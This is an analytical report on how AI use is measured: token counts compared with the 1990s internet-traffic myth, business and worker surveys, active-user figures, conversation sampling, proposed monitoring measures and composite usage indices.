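Each estimate rests on a guess about market share or user behavior, but the guesses are largely independent and the results are close. Researchers could estimate the world's token total the same way, by making separate estimates from company disclosures, chip shipments and electricity use. Published estimates currently rely mostly on company disclosures.

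### How the error spread

In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network operators, Odlyzko (2010) traces the Commerce Department's figure to a white paper by the software company Inktomi. The white paper, whose data stopped at the end of 1996, credited the figure to Mike O'Dell of UUNET, one of the largest backbone providers. The department apparently had a second source. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) found that the department's report cites a phone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power for one statement of the claim.

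Part of the confusion came from mixing up traffic, the data that networks carry, with capacity, the data they could carry. John Sidgmore, who ran internet operations at UUNET's owner WorldCom, told an interviewer in 1998 that the capacity of UUNET's links was growing tenfold a year and that internet revenue was roughly doubling. Prices had not fallen, so Coffman and Odlyzko could not see how both figures could be right unless something unusual was going on. Odlyzko later found a published exchange in which the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity. Each seems to have assumed that they were talking about the same thing.

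Capacity and traffic can grow at different rates. On the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States, capacity grew 165% a year and traffic 88% a year from 1996 to 2001. When the network tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic rose above its trend only briefly.

People were still repeating the claim years after the growth spurt ended. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that in 1999 data traffic was doubling every 90 days. In 2000 James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fiber could not possibly keep up.

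Simple arithmetic shows that internet traffic could not have doubled every three months between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. That rate is a 16-fold increase each year, or almost 17 million-fold over the six years. If traffic had grown that much from 15 terabytes a month, each of 500 million users would have averaged about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most users had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits a second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

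Odlyzko's figure was open to dispute. The consulting firm RHK put growth at about 200% a year. According to Caslon, the network pioneers Lawrence Roberts and Vint Cerf also disagreed: Roberts estimated that traffic was growing fourfold a year in early 2001, while Cerf thought 80% to 100% was more likely. Roberts's estimate, the highest of these, was still far below 16-fold.

### What the error did to network investment

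If demand had been growing 16-fold a year, almost any new cable would have paid for itself. Coffman and Odlyzko write in *Growth of the Internet* that high growth, and the belief that it was even higher, led to a surge of investment in telecommunications. The crash came in 2000, when investors realized that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic. The Economist later quoted Odlyzko's estimate that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere.

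No one knows how much of this money the false growth rate accounts for. Odlyzko says it "surely helped inflate" the bubble in optical networking stocks, but investors were also paying high prices for internet companies that owned no cables. Traffic that doubled every year would also have justified a lot of construction.

The published token counts are more reliable in one respect, because Google and OpenRouter count tokens on their own systems, whereas the people who repeated the claim about internet traffic had no measurements. OpenRouter's tokens doubled about every ten weeks for more than two and a half years, so growth faster than the Commerce Department's figure is possible, at least on one platform. Current demand for computing is also less hypothetical than demand for fiber was in 2000, since Google said in July 2026 that it could not meet all of it.

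Projecting a short spurt forward is just as risky, though. Google's monthly token total doubled between May and June 2025. If it had kept doubling every month, it would have reached about 2,000 times its June level by the following May, but it reached only 3.3 times that level.

Token growth is also harder to check against what people can physically do. Modem speeds and hours online put a limit on traffic per user, but nothing similar limits agents, which run without anyone at the keyboard. If OpenRouter's volume kept doubling every ten weeks for two more years, it would reach about 6 million tokens a day for every person alive, which is only about as many as two of the 50-call agent tasks in the earlier example would use. Chips and electricity are firmer limits, but efficiency gains keep raising them.

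### Traffic growth with the same users

Coffman and Odlyzko noted that a count of users doesn't measure how intensively people use the internet. Their own data show that traffic volume, in turn, doesn't measure how many people use it. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, incoming traffic rose 54-fold, from 453 megabytes a day in March 1993 to 24,676 in March 1998. The university's population can't have grown nearly that much. Some people there first went online in those years, but most of the increase must have come from heavier use.

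In other cases, pricing contributed to the increase in use. America Online's customers tripled their time online, to 45 minutes a day, in the year and a half after the company introduced a flat monthly fee. As with AI subscriptions, customers no longer paid more for extra use.

Odlyzko also warned against treating growth in traffic as the speed at which people change their habits. Apart from the web and browsers, he wrote, new products and services on the internet still took about a decade to reach a large part of society, long enough for traffic to double ten times. Because a byte is always eight bits, engineers could calculate directly from traffic how much cable they needed, but a planner who starts from tokens must first know how many are cached and what size of model processes them.

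### Date of arrival and intensity of use

Many technologies are measured by counts, such as the number of telephones, cars or kilowatt-hours, that have no known ceiling like corn acreage. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used such counts in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They assume that use of a technology follows a curve of the same basic shape in every country, but that the curve is further to the right in countries that adopt it later and lower in countries that use it less.

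Researchers can tell these two differences apart from the shape of the curve, because use grows fastest in percentage terms soon after a technology arrives. Suppose country A's use per person is 100 units ten years after arrival, 400 after 20 years, 800 after 30 and 1,200 after 40. In that same fortieth year, country B uses 100 units per person, up from 25 a decade earlier. B's use has quadrupled in ten years, as A's did between its tenth and twentieth years, so the technology probably reached B 20 years after A. At that stage A used 400 units, four times as many as B does now. The twelvefold gap between the countries therefore combines a threefold gap from late arrival (1,200 against 400) with a fourfold gap from lower intensity (400 against 100).

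Comin and Hobijn applied a more elaborate version of this method to 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Mestieri found that the delay between technologies arriving in rich and poor countries had shrunk over time, but the gap in how intensively countries used them had widened. In their model, late arrival explains much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity explain the divergence in the twentieth.

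This is the best historical argument for counting tokens. People in most countries could use chatbots within months of their release, so arrival dates will tell us little about differences between countries. How much people use AI may matter far more, and a survey of only whether they have used it would miss this. However, Comin and Mestieri's "intensity" is broader than use per user. A country may have few telephones per person because most people have none, and their method does not distinguish this from many people using the technology lightly.

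Applying the method to tokens would require totals by the user's country, which few publishers provide, and a unit that stays the same across languages. The method would also produce an error when programmers in a country that has long used chatbots switch to agents, because the sharp rise in the country's token count would look like the rapid growth that follows a recent arrival.

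## Surveys, user counts and samples of conversations

Unlike token counts, surveys of firms or workers have a known denominator, so they can measure the share using AI, just as corn acreage made it possible to calculate the share planted with hybrid seed. But estimates of AI use from surveys taken in the same month range from 12% to 78%, depending on the respondents, the wording of the question and how recent or frequent the use must be to count.

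### The US Census Bureau's two-week question

The most frequent official series comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers all nonfarm American businesses with employees, according to a summary from the National Academies. The Bureau divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys a different group every two weeks, reaching each business about every 12 weeks. In the latest results, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 25.0% of businesses used AI, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The 28.2% that expected to use AI within six months almost certainly include current users, although Lichtenberg calls them "another 28.2%", since expected use was only about three points above actual use in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

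The question has changed twice in a year. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) shows that the measured rate jumped from about 10% to 17% because firms could now include marketing, accounting and administration. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the jump was largest among manufacturers, whose rate rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level. Joining the two series makes business use appear to rise from 10% to 25% in a year, but nearly half of that increase came from the new wording.

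The second change followed an executive order. Since October 19, 2026, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Bureau also replaced examples of techniques, such as machine learning, with examples of uses, such as marketing and coding, which could remind more respondents of AI they already have. So far the effect looks small. In Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the figure was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0%.

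Small movements like these mean little. According to Allen, each survey gets about 20,000 responses, or one for every ten businesses contacted. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points at a rate of 25%, and a different group of businesses answers each time. The low response rate is a bigger worry, because businesses that ignore the survey may use AI more or less than those that reply.

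About a tenth of respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. The Bureau appears to keep them in the denominator, since the yes and no answers from health care businesses in one survey (27.6% and 63.0%) add up to only 90.6%. Leaving them out would raise the national rate from 25% to about 28%.

### Counting firms and counting employees

Most American firms are small, but most employees work for large ones, which use AI more. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with Willison's averages of the Census results from July to October 2026. The rate for the smallest firms is approximate because the Census Bureau divides them into four groups with rates between 21% and 24%.

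| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by the share of firms gives an adoption rate of 23%, and weighting the same answers by employment gives 34%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) shows a similar gap in Census data for the winter of 2025–26, with use at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment.

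An employment-weighted rate counts everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, including those who don't use it themselves, so it is not the share of workers who use AI. If one department of a company with 10,000 staff uses a chatbot, all 10,000 count. Allen treats such figures as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

Some surveys report high rates even without weighting by employment. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed about 1,000 executives and found an employment-weighted rate of 78%. Counting each firm equally still gives 69%, nearly four times the Census figure. More than a quarter of the firms in the Atlanta sample had at least 250 employees, compared with 2% of the firms that answered the Census Bureau. The Atlanta survey also listed seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a factory with robots and no language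 model could count as a user.

### Any use, weekly use and daily use

Comparing answers from the same people shows the effect of the time period most clearly. The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly academic survey of 5,000 to 6,000 Americans, asks "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and then how often they used it in the past week. Gallup surveys more than 20,000 employees each quarter and reports use at different frequencies.

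| Share of US workers | Any use | Weekly use | Daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 41% | 35% | 12% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The two surveys define the columns differently. Gallup counts any use as at least a few times a year, and its weekly figure requires use a few times a week, while the other survey requires use only once in the past week. That is probably why Gallup's weekly figure is lower even though its survey took place nine months later. A journalist could accurately report from Gallup's data that half of employees use AI at work or that one in six do, depending on how often someone must use it to be counted.

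Frequent use is growing faster than occasional use. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that in August 2025, 45% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. Over the following year, the share using it at least a few times a year rose by about a sixth and the share using it daily rose by more than half, so daily users went from 22% of all users to 30%. However, Gallup's respondents report their habits from memory, and "daily" covers both people who ask one question a day and people who run agents all afternoon.

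Surveys of the general population disagree even when they ask about the same period. In late 2025, 3,382 of the 5,660 respondents in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) had used an AI service in the previous week, or 60% before weighting. Ipsos (2026) found that 50% of American adults had done so in March, and SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put the figure at 65% in May. Use can't have fallen by 10 points over the winter and then risen by 15 in two months, so differences between the samples probably account for much of the gap. Ipsos recruits its panel from randomly chosen addresses, while people who sign up for online surveys themselves are likely to use AI more than average. Some respondents also tick boxes carelessly, and Epoch AI included a fictitious service in its October 2026 survey to detect this.

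Changing who counts as a user can affect a survey's result as much as changing the sample. In June 2025, a Census Bureau survey asked people whether anyone in their household had used AI in the past two months, and 57% said yes. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* describes this as 57% of Americans having used AI tools. But a parent who hadn't used AI could answer yes because a teenager in the household had used ChatGPT for homework.

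### Official figures from Europe and China

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates an annual survey of firms with at least 10 employees. The survey covers eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, rather than using one general question about AI. In 2025, 20% of EU firms of this size used at least one of the eight, up from 13.5% in 2024.

The European data help explain why the old American question produced such low rates. Only about a fifth of European firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. The St. Louis Fed's economists used this relationship to predict that a broad question would give a rate of 34% in the United States, but the new Census question gave 17%. The economists suspect that a list of specific technologies reminds respondents of uses that a general question misses. The American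 and European rates are therefore too close, and the questions too different, to show where more firms use AI. Surveys of workers find more use in the United States than in Europe.

The most specific figure for China comes from Wang Weiming, chief engineer at the industry ministry. Xinhua reported in August 2026 that, according to Wang, over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue above 20 million yuan (a little under $3 million) used AI. Wang didn't give the sample, the question asked or the time period. If the ministry counts any firm that has ever installed an AI inspection camera, the 30% could include firms that make very little use of AI. The figure can't be compared with the American rate for manufacturers, about 12% at the end of 2025, because the American rate includes very small workshops and covers only two weeks.

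### Reported effects on profit and productivity

Some surveys include direct questions about value. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveys executives and managers in many countries about once a year. The respondents aren't a random sample, and larger firms and people interested in AI are probably overrepresented. The 37% figure also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a company whose profit rose by a tenth of a percent counts the same as one whose profit doubled.

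For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their own firm over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A company can increase its profit by saving money on customer service without its executives noticing a change in output per worker. McKinsey's survey was also done later. Both surveys rely on managers' judgments about what would have happened without AI, which few firms have measured. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in business.

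### Active users

Companies report daily, weekly or monthly active users, meaning the number of distinct accounts or devices that used a product at least once in that period. Suppose an app has 100 users, of whom 10 use it every day, 40 once a week and 50 once a month. It has about 17 active users on an average day, 62 in an average week and 100 in a month. Google reports monthly users of its Gemini app and OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT, so comparing the two figures makes Gemini look larger relative to ChatGPT than it is.

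The number of accounts also differs from the number of people. Someone with separate accounts for home and work counts twice, while a family that shares a login counts once. Adding up companies' figures introduces a further error, because people who use several services are counted more than once. In the March 2026 survey, Ipsos asked, "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" ChatGPT had 31%, Gemini 21% and Microsoft Copilot 11%, and the shares for the next six services added up to 20%. The sum is 83%, but only 50% of respondents had used any service. Adding up the services' own user counts would therefore overstate the number of American users by about two thirds.

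*Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), by Misra and colleagues at Microsoft, compares countries by "AI user share", the percentage of a country's working-age population that uses AI tools. They estimate this share from anonymized data on what people do on devices running Microsoft's software, then adjust for how many people in the country have such devices and for use on phones, which the data mostly don't cover.

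The adjustments strongly affect the estimate. In a country where 40% of working-age people have a computer and 30% of the computers in Microsoft's data show AI use, the estimate before counting phone users would be 12% of working-age people. Including phone users would raise it to 18% with a multiplier of 1.5, or 24% with a multiplier of 2. In poorer countries, where many people have only a phone, the estimate depends more on this multiplier and less on what Microsoft observes.

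Microsoft estimated that about 16% of people worldwide used AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, at 28%, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, both at 60% or more. The American figure is about half of what surveys found around the same time. Some survey respondents may overstate their use, but Microsoft's data may also miss a lot of use. Microsoft's estimates are probably better for ranking similar countries and following trends than for establishing how many people use AI.

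### What conversations show about tasks

Surveys rarely ask in much detail what tasks people use AI for, and user counts don't cover tasks at all. Two AI companies collect some of this information by sampling conversations and having a model classify them, so researchers can see the categories without reading the conversations.

The Anthropic Economic Index began in February 2025 with an analysis of about a million Claude conversations. A model matched each conversation to one of roughly 20,000 tasks in O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. It also classified whether the person delegated the task or worked through it with Claude. More than a third of the conversations matched computing and mathematical tasks. In September 2025 Anthropic added a sample of API traffic, 77% of which was delegated work, compared with about half of the conversations in the Claude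 app. Studies of chat apps alone would therefore understate how much work people hand over to AI.

A match doesn't show that the work was part of anyone's job, because a student's conversation about debugging a homework exercise looks much like a professional programmer's. The database lists the tasks of existing occupations, so it also has no good category for work people only began doing because of AI.

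*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and several universities, classified about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Practical advice, finding information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. The number of messages related to work more than tripled between June 2024 and June 2025, but other use grew even faster, so work's share of messages fell from 47% to 27%. The study left out business accounts and the API, and many people may have moved their work use there, so the falling share is not evidence that people moved away from using AI at work.

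Programming's measured share of AI use depends heavily on the provider and the unit. At various points in 2025, it accounted for about 4% of ChatGPT messages, over a third of Claude conversations and more than half of OpenRouter's tokens. Claude and OpenRouter attract more programmers, but even within a single product, programming would make up a larger share of tokens than of conversations. If 4 out of 100 conversations are coding sessions of 500,000 tokens each and the other 96 use 2,000 tokens each, programming is 4% of conversations and 91% of tokens.

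Borri and colleagues call Anthropic's index the "most prominent and comprehensive public measure of AI demand" but note that it covers only one provider. In the Ipsos survey, 3% of adults had used Claude in the past week, or about one in seventeen of those who had used any AI service. About three in five of those who had used any AI service had used ChatGPT. Many people use more than one model, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can observe what its users do with a competitor's. Researchers could get closer to measuring the whole market by weighting each provider's results by its number of users, but the companies would have to classify conversations in the same way, and at present they use different categories.

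### Growth over the same year

The table roughly compares tokens, users and firms from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026. It uses Google's API rate because Google has not updated its monthly total since May. The Census figures stop at the last survey before the October rewording, so they cover about ten and a half months.

| Measure | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed by Google's API, per minute | 7 billion | 32 billion | 4.6-fold |
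| Monthly users of the Gemini app | about 650 million | over 1 billion | 1.5-fold |
| US businesses that use AI | 17.3% | 24.6% | 1.4-fold |

All three figures can be right. To see how, imagine a country in which they all describe the same users:

total tokens = firms using AI × users per firm × tokens per user

Suppose that 173 of the country's 1,000 firms use AI at first and 246 do a year later. The number of users rises from 2,000 to 3,080, so users per firm rise by only 8%. Total tokens rise from 10 billion to 46 billion, so average tokens per user triple, from 5 million to about 15 million. Most of the growth in tokens comes from heavier use, and none of it comes from counting errors.

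The three measures cover different people. Developers use Google's API, consumers around the world use the app, and the Census Bureau asks only American businesses. Some of the API's growth may come from wider use that the other two measures miss. If a bank's chatbot runs on Gemini and gains a million customers, Google's API processes more tokens, but the Gemini app gains no users and the bank already counted as a business that uses AI. The threefold rise in tokens per user is therefore only an illustration, though Gallup's finding that daily use grew faster than occasional use fits the general pattern.

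The business survey is also the only one of the three with a natural maximum, so Griliches's method for hybrid corn works on it. If all firms eventually adopt AI, the Census figures imply a speed of about 0.5, the same as for hybrid corn in Georgia and half the speed in Iowa. At that speed, half of American firms would be using AI around the end of 2028. But less than a year of data is too little to estimate reliably what share of firms will eventually adopt AI. If that share were 50%, the speed so far would be about 0.7, and half of the eventual adopters would already be using AI.

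### Use that respondents don't report

Surveys miss AI that people don't notice. If an accounting program starts using a model to sort invoices, a business owner may still tell the Census Bureau that the business doesn't use AI. Spending records also miss AI that is included in the price of other software, and they leave out free tools. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* used payment records to put adoption at 46.6% of businesses in January 2026, but its data cover Ramp's own customers, who may be more inclined than other firms to buy new software. User counts can be too high. Google, for example, counts people as users of its search summaries even if they never asked for one.

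Employees may also use AI without telling their managers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so in some firms staff started using AI before the firm did. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the gap between surveys of workers and firms, because executives now report high rates of use. They may exaggerate these rates, since investors expect companies to use AI.

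Agents that run without anyone present are the hardest to capture. Suppose a company sets up agents to check its invoices every night and later expands the work a hundredfold. The company tells the Census Bureau that it uses AI both before and after the expansion. Its clerks may truthfully tell Gallup that they never use AI, and the number of active users stays the same because the agents work through a single API account. Of the measures discussed so far, only tokens, model calls and spending would show the increase.

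In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that heavy use of this kind is still rare among American firms, most of which use AI lightly or not at all. They also compare survey and platform data on open-weight models. These models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, but fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI in March 2026 used them. Carollo and colleagues attribute the difference to the platforms' heavy users and suggest that these users' choices may be an early sign of what others will do.

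## What monitoring bodies should track

Agencies monitor AI use for different purposes, so they need different numbers. A statistical office wants to know how many people and firms use AI and, eventually, how much AI adds to economic output. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, needs figures it can compare across its members. Competition authorities look at who sells the models and how easily buyers can switch. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, need to know how much work AI does without supervision and how often it goes wrong.

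Token counts are most directly useful to energy agencies, which have to plan for the load from data centers, but even they need to know who uses the tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates demand if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as Meta's staff do, or as heavily as Apple reportedly allows some engineers to. The estimates range from 10 to 350 trillion output tokens a day.

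### Standards for counting tokens

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, began work in July 2026 on a standard due in December 2028. *Token-Based Evaluation Framework for Energy and Carbon Efficiency of AI Inference* (2026) would set statistical boundaries for input and output tokens and define indicators such as energy per token. China Telecom, Huawei and another Chinese technology group support the project. Its published summary doesn't mention cached or reasoning tokens, which cause much of the confusion in current totals.

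Companies that buy AI want bills they can compare. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing technology costs, maintains a common billing format called FOCUS. According to the foundation's *FOCUS for AI*, a charge for input tokens has separate columns for quantity and unit. But each provider defines its own unit, so a million tokens can represent different amounts of text at different providers. SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) calls the wider problem a "data normalization crisis". In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Tokenomics Foundation, with 30 initial members, to develop open standards for measuring the cost and value of AI.

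China already publishes a national count, but its officials are still working out how to interpret it. Wang Wei, a department head at the National Data Development Research Institute, told Southern Metropolis Daily in September 2026 that there was no agreed way to judge how much value tokens create, and that the framework for counting their production and consumption was still under study. The institute plans to work on a monitoring system for the industry and ways to assess results. Its director, Hu Jianbo, said that a million tokens might cost a few yuan in ordinary chat and tens or hundreds of times as much in medicine or finance (贾, 2026, *当“Token”成为价值标尺*). A report by another state institute, summarized in 人民邮电报's *Token成为支撑智能经济有序运转的价值标尺* (2026), recommends common metering rules and national indices of token prices and quality.

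A standard defines how companies should count tokens, but they may still choose not to report the counts. Chinese law requires responses to the national data survey, and a statistical office elsewhere would need a similar legal basis to require the provider returns proposed here.

### A recommended set of measures

The following set is a recommendation, not an existing standard.

| Measure | Definition | Denominator | Source | Frequency | Error it guards against |
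|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | People or firms that used AI for a named task in the past week | All people or firms in the group, including non-users | Household and business surveys | Quarterly | Mistaking heavy use by a few for wide use |
| Share of work | Working hours or tasks in which people used AI or delegated to it | All working hours or tasks | Labor surveys, with diaries for a subsample | Yearly | Counting one question a week the same as constant use |
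| Tokens | New input, cached input, reasoning and other output, split by agent or human-started use; own products, own staff or outside customers; and the user's country | Active users, tasks and model calls in the same return | Providers' returns | Quarterly | Mistaking longer tasks or built-in features for new users |
| Real spending | Spending on AI, adjusted by a quality-adjusted price index | All business spending on software | Business surveys, providers' revenue and price lists | Quarterly | Treating cheap and expensive tokens as equal |
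| Results | Completed tasks that users accept, or time saved | Tasks started, or the time a comparison group needs | Sample audits and experiments | Yearly | Treating tokens or spending as a benefit |

Breadth comes first because it is the only one of the five measures that shows who is left out. The OECD (2026) found that 41.1% of employed people used generative AI, compared with 12.5% of retired and other inactive people. Use differed by 53.6 percentage points between age groups but only 4.2 between men and women. In 2025, 20.2% of firms used AI. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found in data from 15 countries that larger firms use more AI and that the mix of industries doesn't explain the difference. Agencies should therefore publish rates of AI use by firm size within each industry.

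Household surveys rarely ask about AI, according to an ITU expert group that is studying how to add such questions. Web traffic data can fill some of the gap sooner. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses visits to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to estimate that over half of people aged 25 to 34 used a chatbot in February 2026, and about 8% of those 65 and over. This method misses other chatbots and doesn't show what people use chatbots for.

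Definitions in AI surveys go out of date quickly, as the Census Bureau's two changes of wording showed. When an agency changes a question, it can give the old wording to a random half of respondents and the new wording to the other half for several rounds, so that readers can see how much of the change in the results comes from the wording. The agency should keep publishing both series during the overlap, because the ratio between them may have been different in earlier years.

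The share of work also reflects how much each adopter uses the technology, as the hybrid share of corn acreage does. Suppose half the staff at two firms use AI, for one hour of a 40-hour week at the first firm and 20 hours at the second. Breadth is 50% at both, but AI assists 1.25% of working hours at the first and 25% at the second. Measuring only hours would miss agents that work overnight, so the survey should also ask which tasks people have delegated.

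Breakdowns of the token count matter more than the total. Separating cached from new input shows how much of the growth comes from repeated input, and separating a provider's own products from outside customers would show what makes up the other three quarters of Google's total. Sorting by the user's country prevents a Texan company's use of DeepSeek from counting as use in China. To avoid double counting, the company whose machines run the model should report the tokens, and resellers should report only where their customers are.

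Providers will object that these splits reveal trade secrets. Monitoring bodies could ask for ranges instead of exact figures. Peking University's *中国词元经济优秀实践案例* (2026), a form for organizations that produce or use tokens, offers five bands for yearly volume. Its top band starts at 100 billion tokens, which is too low to distinguish between large users. Meta's heaviest user passed that level in a single month, and ByteDance, at its August rate, would process about 66 quadrillion tokens a year, over 600,000 times the threshold. It would be better for providers to give the statistical office exact figures in confidence, and for the office to publish only totals that cover several companies. Where one company dominates, as ByteDance may in China, the office would have to merge categories or leave some out.

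The return contains counts and no text, which limits the privacy risk. Sorting conversations by task requires access to their content, but a company can have a model classify a sample internally, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do, and share only the totals. The office should also suppress counts for very small groups, such as three users in a small country.

Reporting tokens and calls should take little extra work, since providers already record them for billing. Identifying tasks and agents would take new work. An agency could require the full report only from companies that process more than, say, 10 trillion tokens a month, about 0.3% of Google's total in May 2026.

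Monitoring bodies need a price index to measure real growth in spending, and the choice of index has a large effect on the result. According to *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 51% a year. Zhang and colleagues estimated that prices fell 71% a year, and Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold annual fall. If spending doubles in a year, real spending rises about fourfold using the OECD's rate, sevenfold using Zhang and colleagues' rate and 26-fold using Epoch AI's. An agency should publish its method and show how the result changes under other reasonable assumptions. It should also track the cost of a few fixed tasks, because agents can use so many more tokens that a task becomes more expensive even as token prices fall.

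Results are the hardest to measure and the most important for judging whether AI is worth its cost. A monitoring body could sample tasks that people gave to AI agents and check a month later whether those people had kept the work. To measure time saved, it should compare randomly assigned groups working with and without AI, since people's own estimates can be badly wrong.

Companies and local governments may try to game the figures if money or status depends on them, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Agencies can reduce the incentive by not tying subsidies to any of the five measures. Publishing all five together also helps, because a company that runs agents on pointless jobs raises its token count but not the number of results that users accept.

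### A tenfold rise in one provider's return

A return that includes users, tasks and calls allows an agency to divide growth among the four terms in the equation for total tokens. Suppose a provider reports these monthly figures a year apart:

| | First year | Second year | Growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1.25 million | 1.25-fold | 10% |
| Tasks per user | 20 | 32 | 1.6-fold | 20% |
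| Model calls per task | 4 | 10 | 2.5-fold | 40% |
| Tokens per call | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2-fold | 30% |
| Total tokens | 400 billion | 4 trillion | 10-fold | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

share of growth = log(growth of the term) ÷ log(growth of the total)

Token use grew tenfold while the number of users grew 1.25-fold, so new users account for about a tenth of the growth on a log scale (log(1.25) ÷ log(10), or 0.097). The number of tasks doubled, from 20 million to 40 million, and the remaining fivefold increase came from more calls per task and longer calls.

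Without logarithms, the share of the increase attributed to new users would depend on the order of the changes. If the number of users rose first, the extra 250,000 people would add 100 billion tokens, or 3% of the increase. If it rose last, after everyone had started to use AI more heavily, the same 250,000 people would add 800 billion, or 22%.

The division also depends on how the provider defines a task. If it ends a task after a pause of ten minutes instead of 30, it will count more tasks and fewer calls in each. However, the definition doesn't affect calls per user, which rise fourfold in the example, from 80 to 320.

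The averages can still hide a change in the mix of tasks. Suppose a chat task takes one call and an agent task takes 31. The average is four calls per task if agents handle 10% of tasks, and ten if they handle 30%. Calls per task can therefore rise 2.5-fold because people give agents a larger share of their tasks, even if no agent task becomes longer. To detect this, an agency needs the four terms separately for agents and for human-started use.

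### Two composite indices

Some researchers combine several measures of AI use into one number. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built one index of AI incidents and another of usage. They wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so that insurers could see whether AI was becoming more reliable.

The usage index combines monthly users of Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed and companies' spending on APIs. Each series is measured relative to its 2023 level, and the index is their average, with API spending counted twice. The usage index rose about 19-fold by 2025, or roughly 350% a year, while the incident index roughly doubled each year. Incidents relative to usage therefore fell by more than 80%.

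Trout and colleagues list the biases of their index. User counts mostly cover consumers and give little information about how intensively they use AI. Reasoning models and Google's search summaries inflate the token series, while more efficient models reduce it. API spending leaves out models that companies run themselves, and the paper doesn't adjust the spending figures for falling prices. Trout and colleagues call their decision to give spending double weight "ad hoc", and they have only three yearly data points.

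Another problem is that an ordinary average gives the fastest-growing series the most influence. API spending grew 25-fold and has double weight, so it could account for more than 40% of the index in 2025.

The paper also tests how the index changes when one series is left out. Without ChatGPT's users, the index rises from 19 to almost 34. In a simple average of six equally weighted series, removing one series couldn't raise the result by more than a fifth, to about 23. The larger rise is probably because the message series has no figure for 2023, so its level depends on the method used to join it to the others. The paper's main finding, that usage grew faster than incidents, holds in nearly all of the tests, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

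For a safety institute, the larger risk is dividing incidents by tokens. If the same tasks took ten times as many tokens and caused the same number of incidents, the rate would fall by 90% even though AI had become no safer. Measuring incidents per completed task would avoid this error, and the institute should calculate that rate separately for agents.

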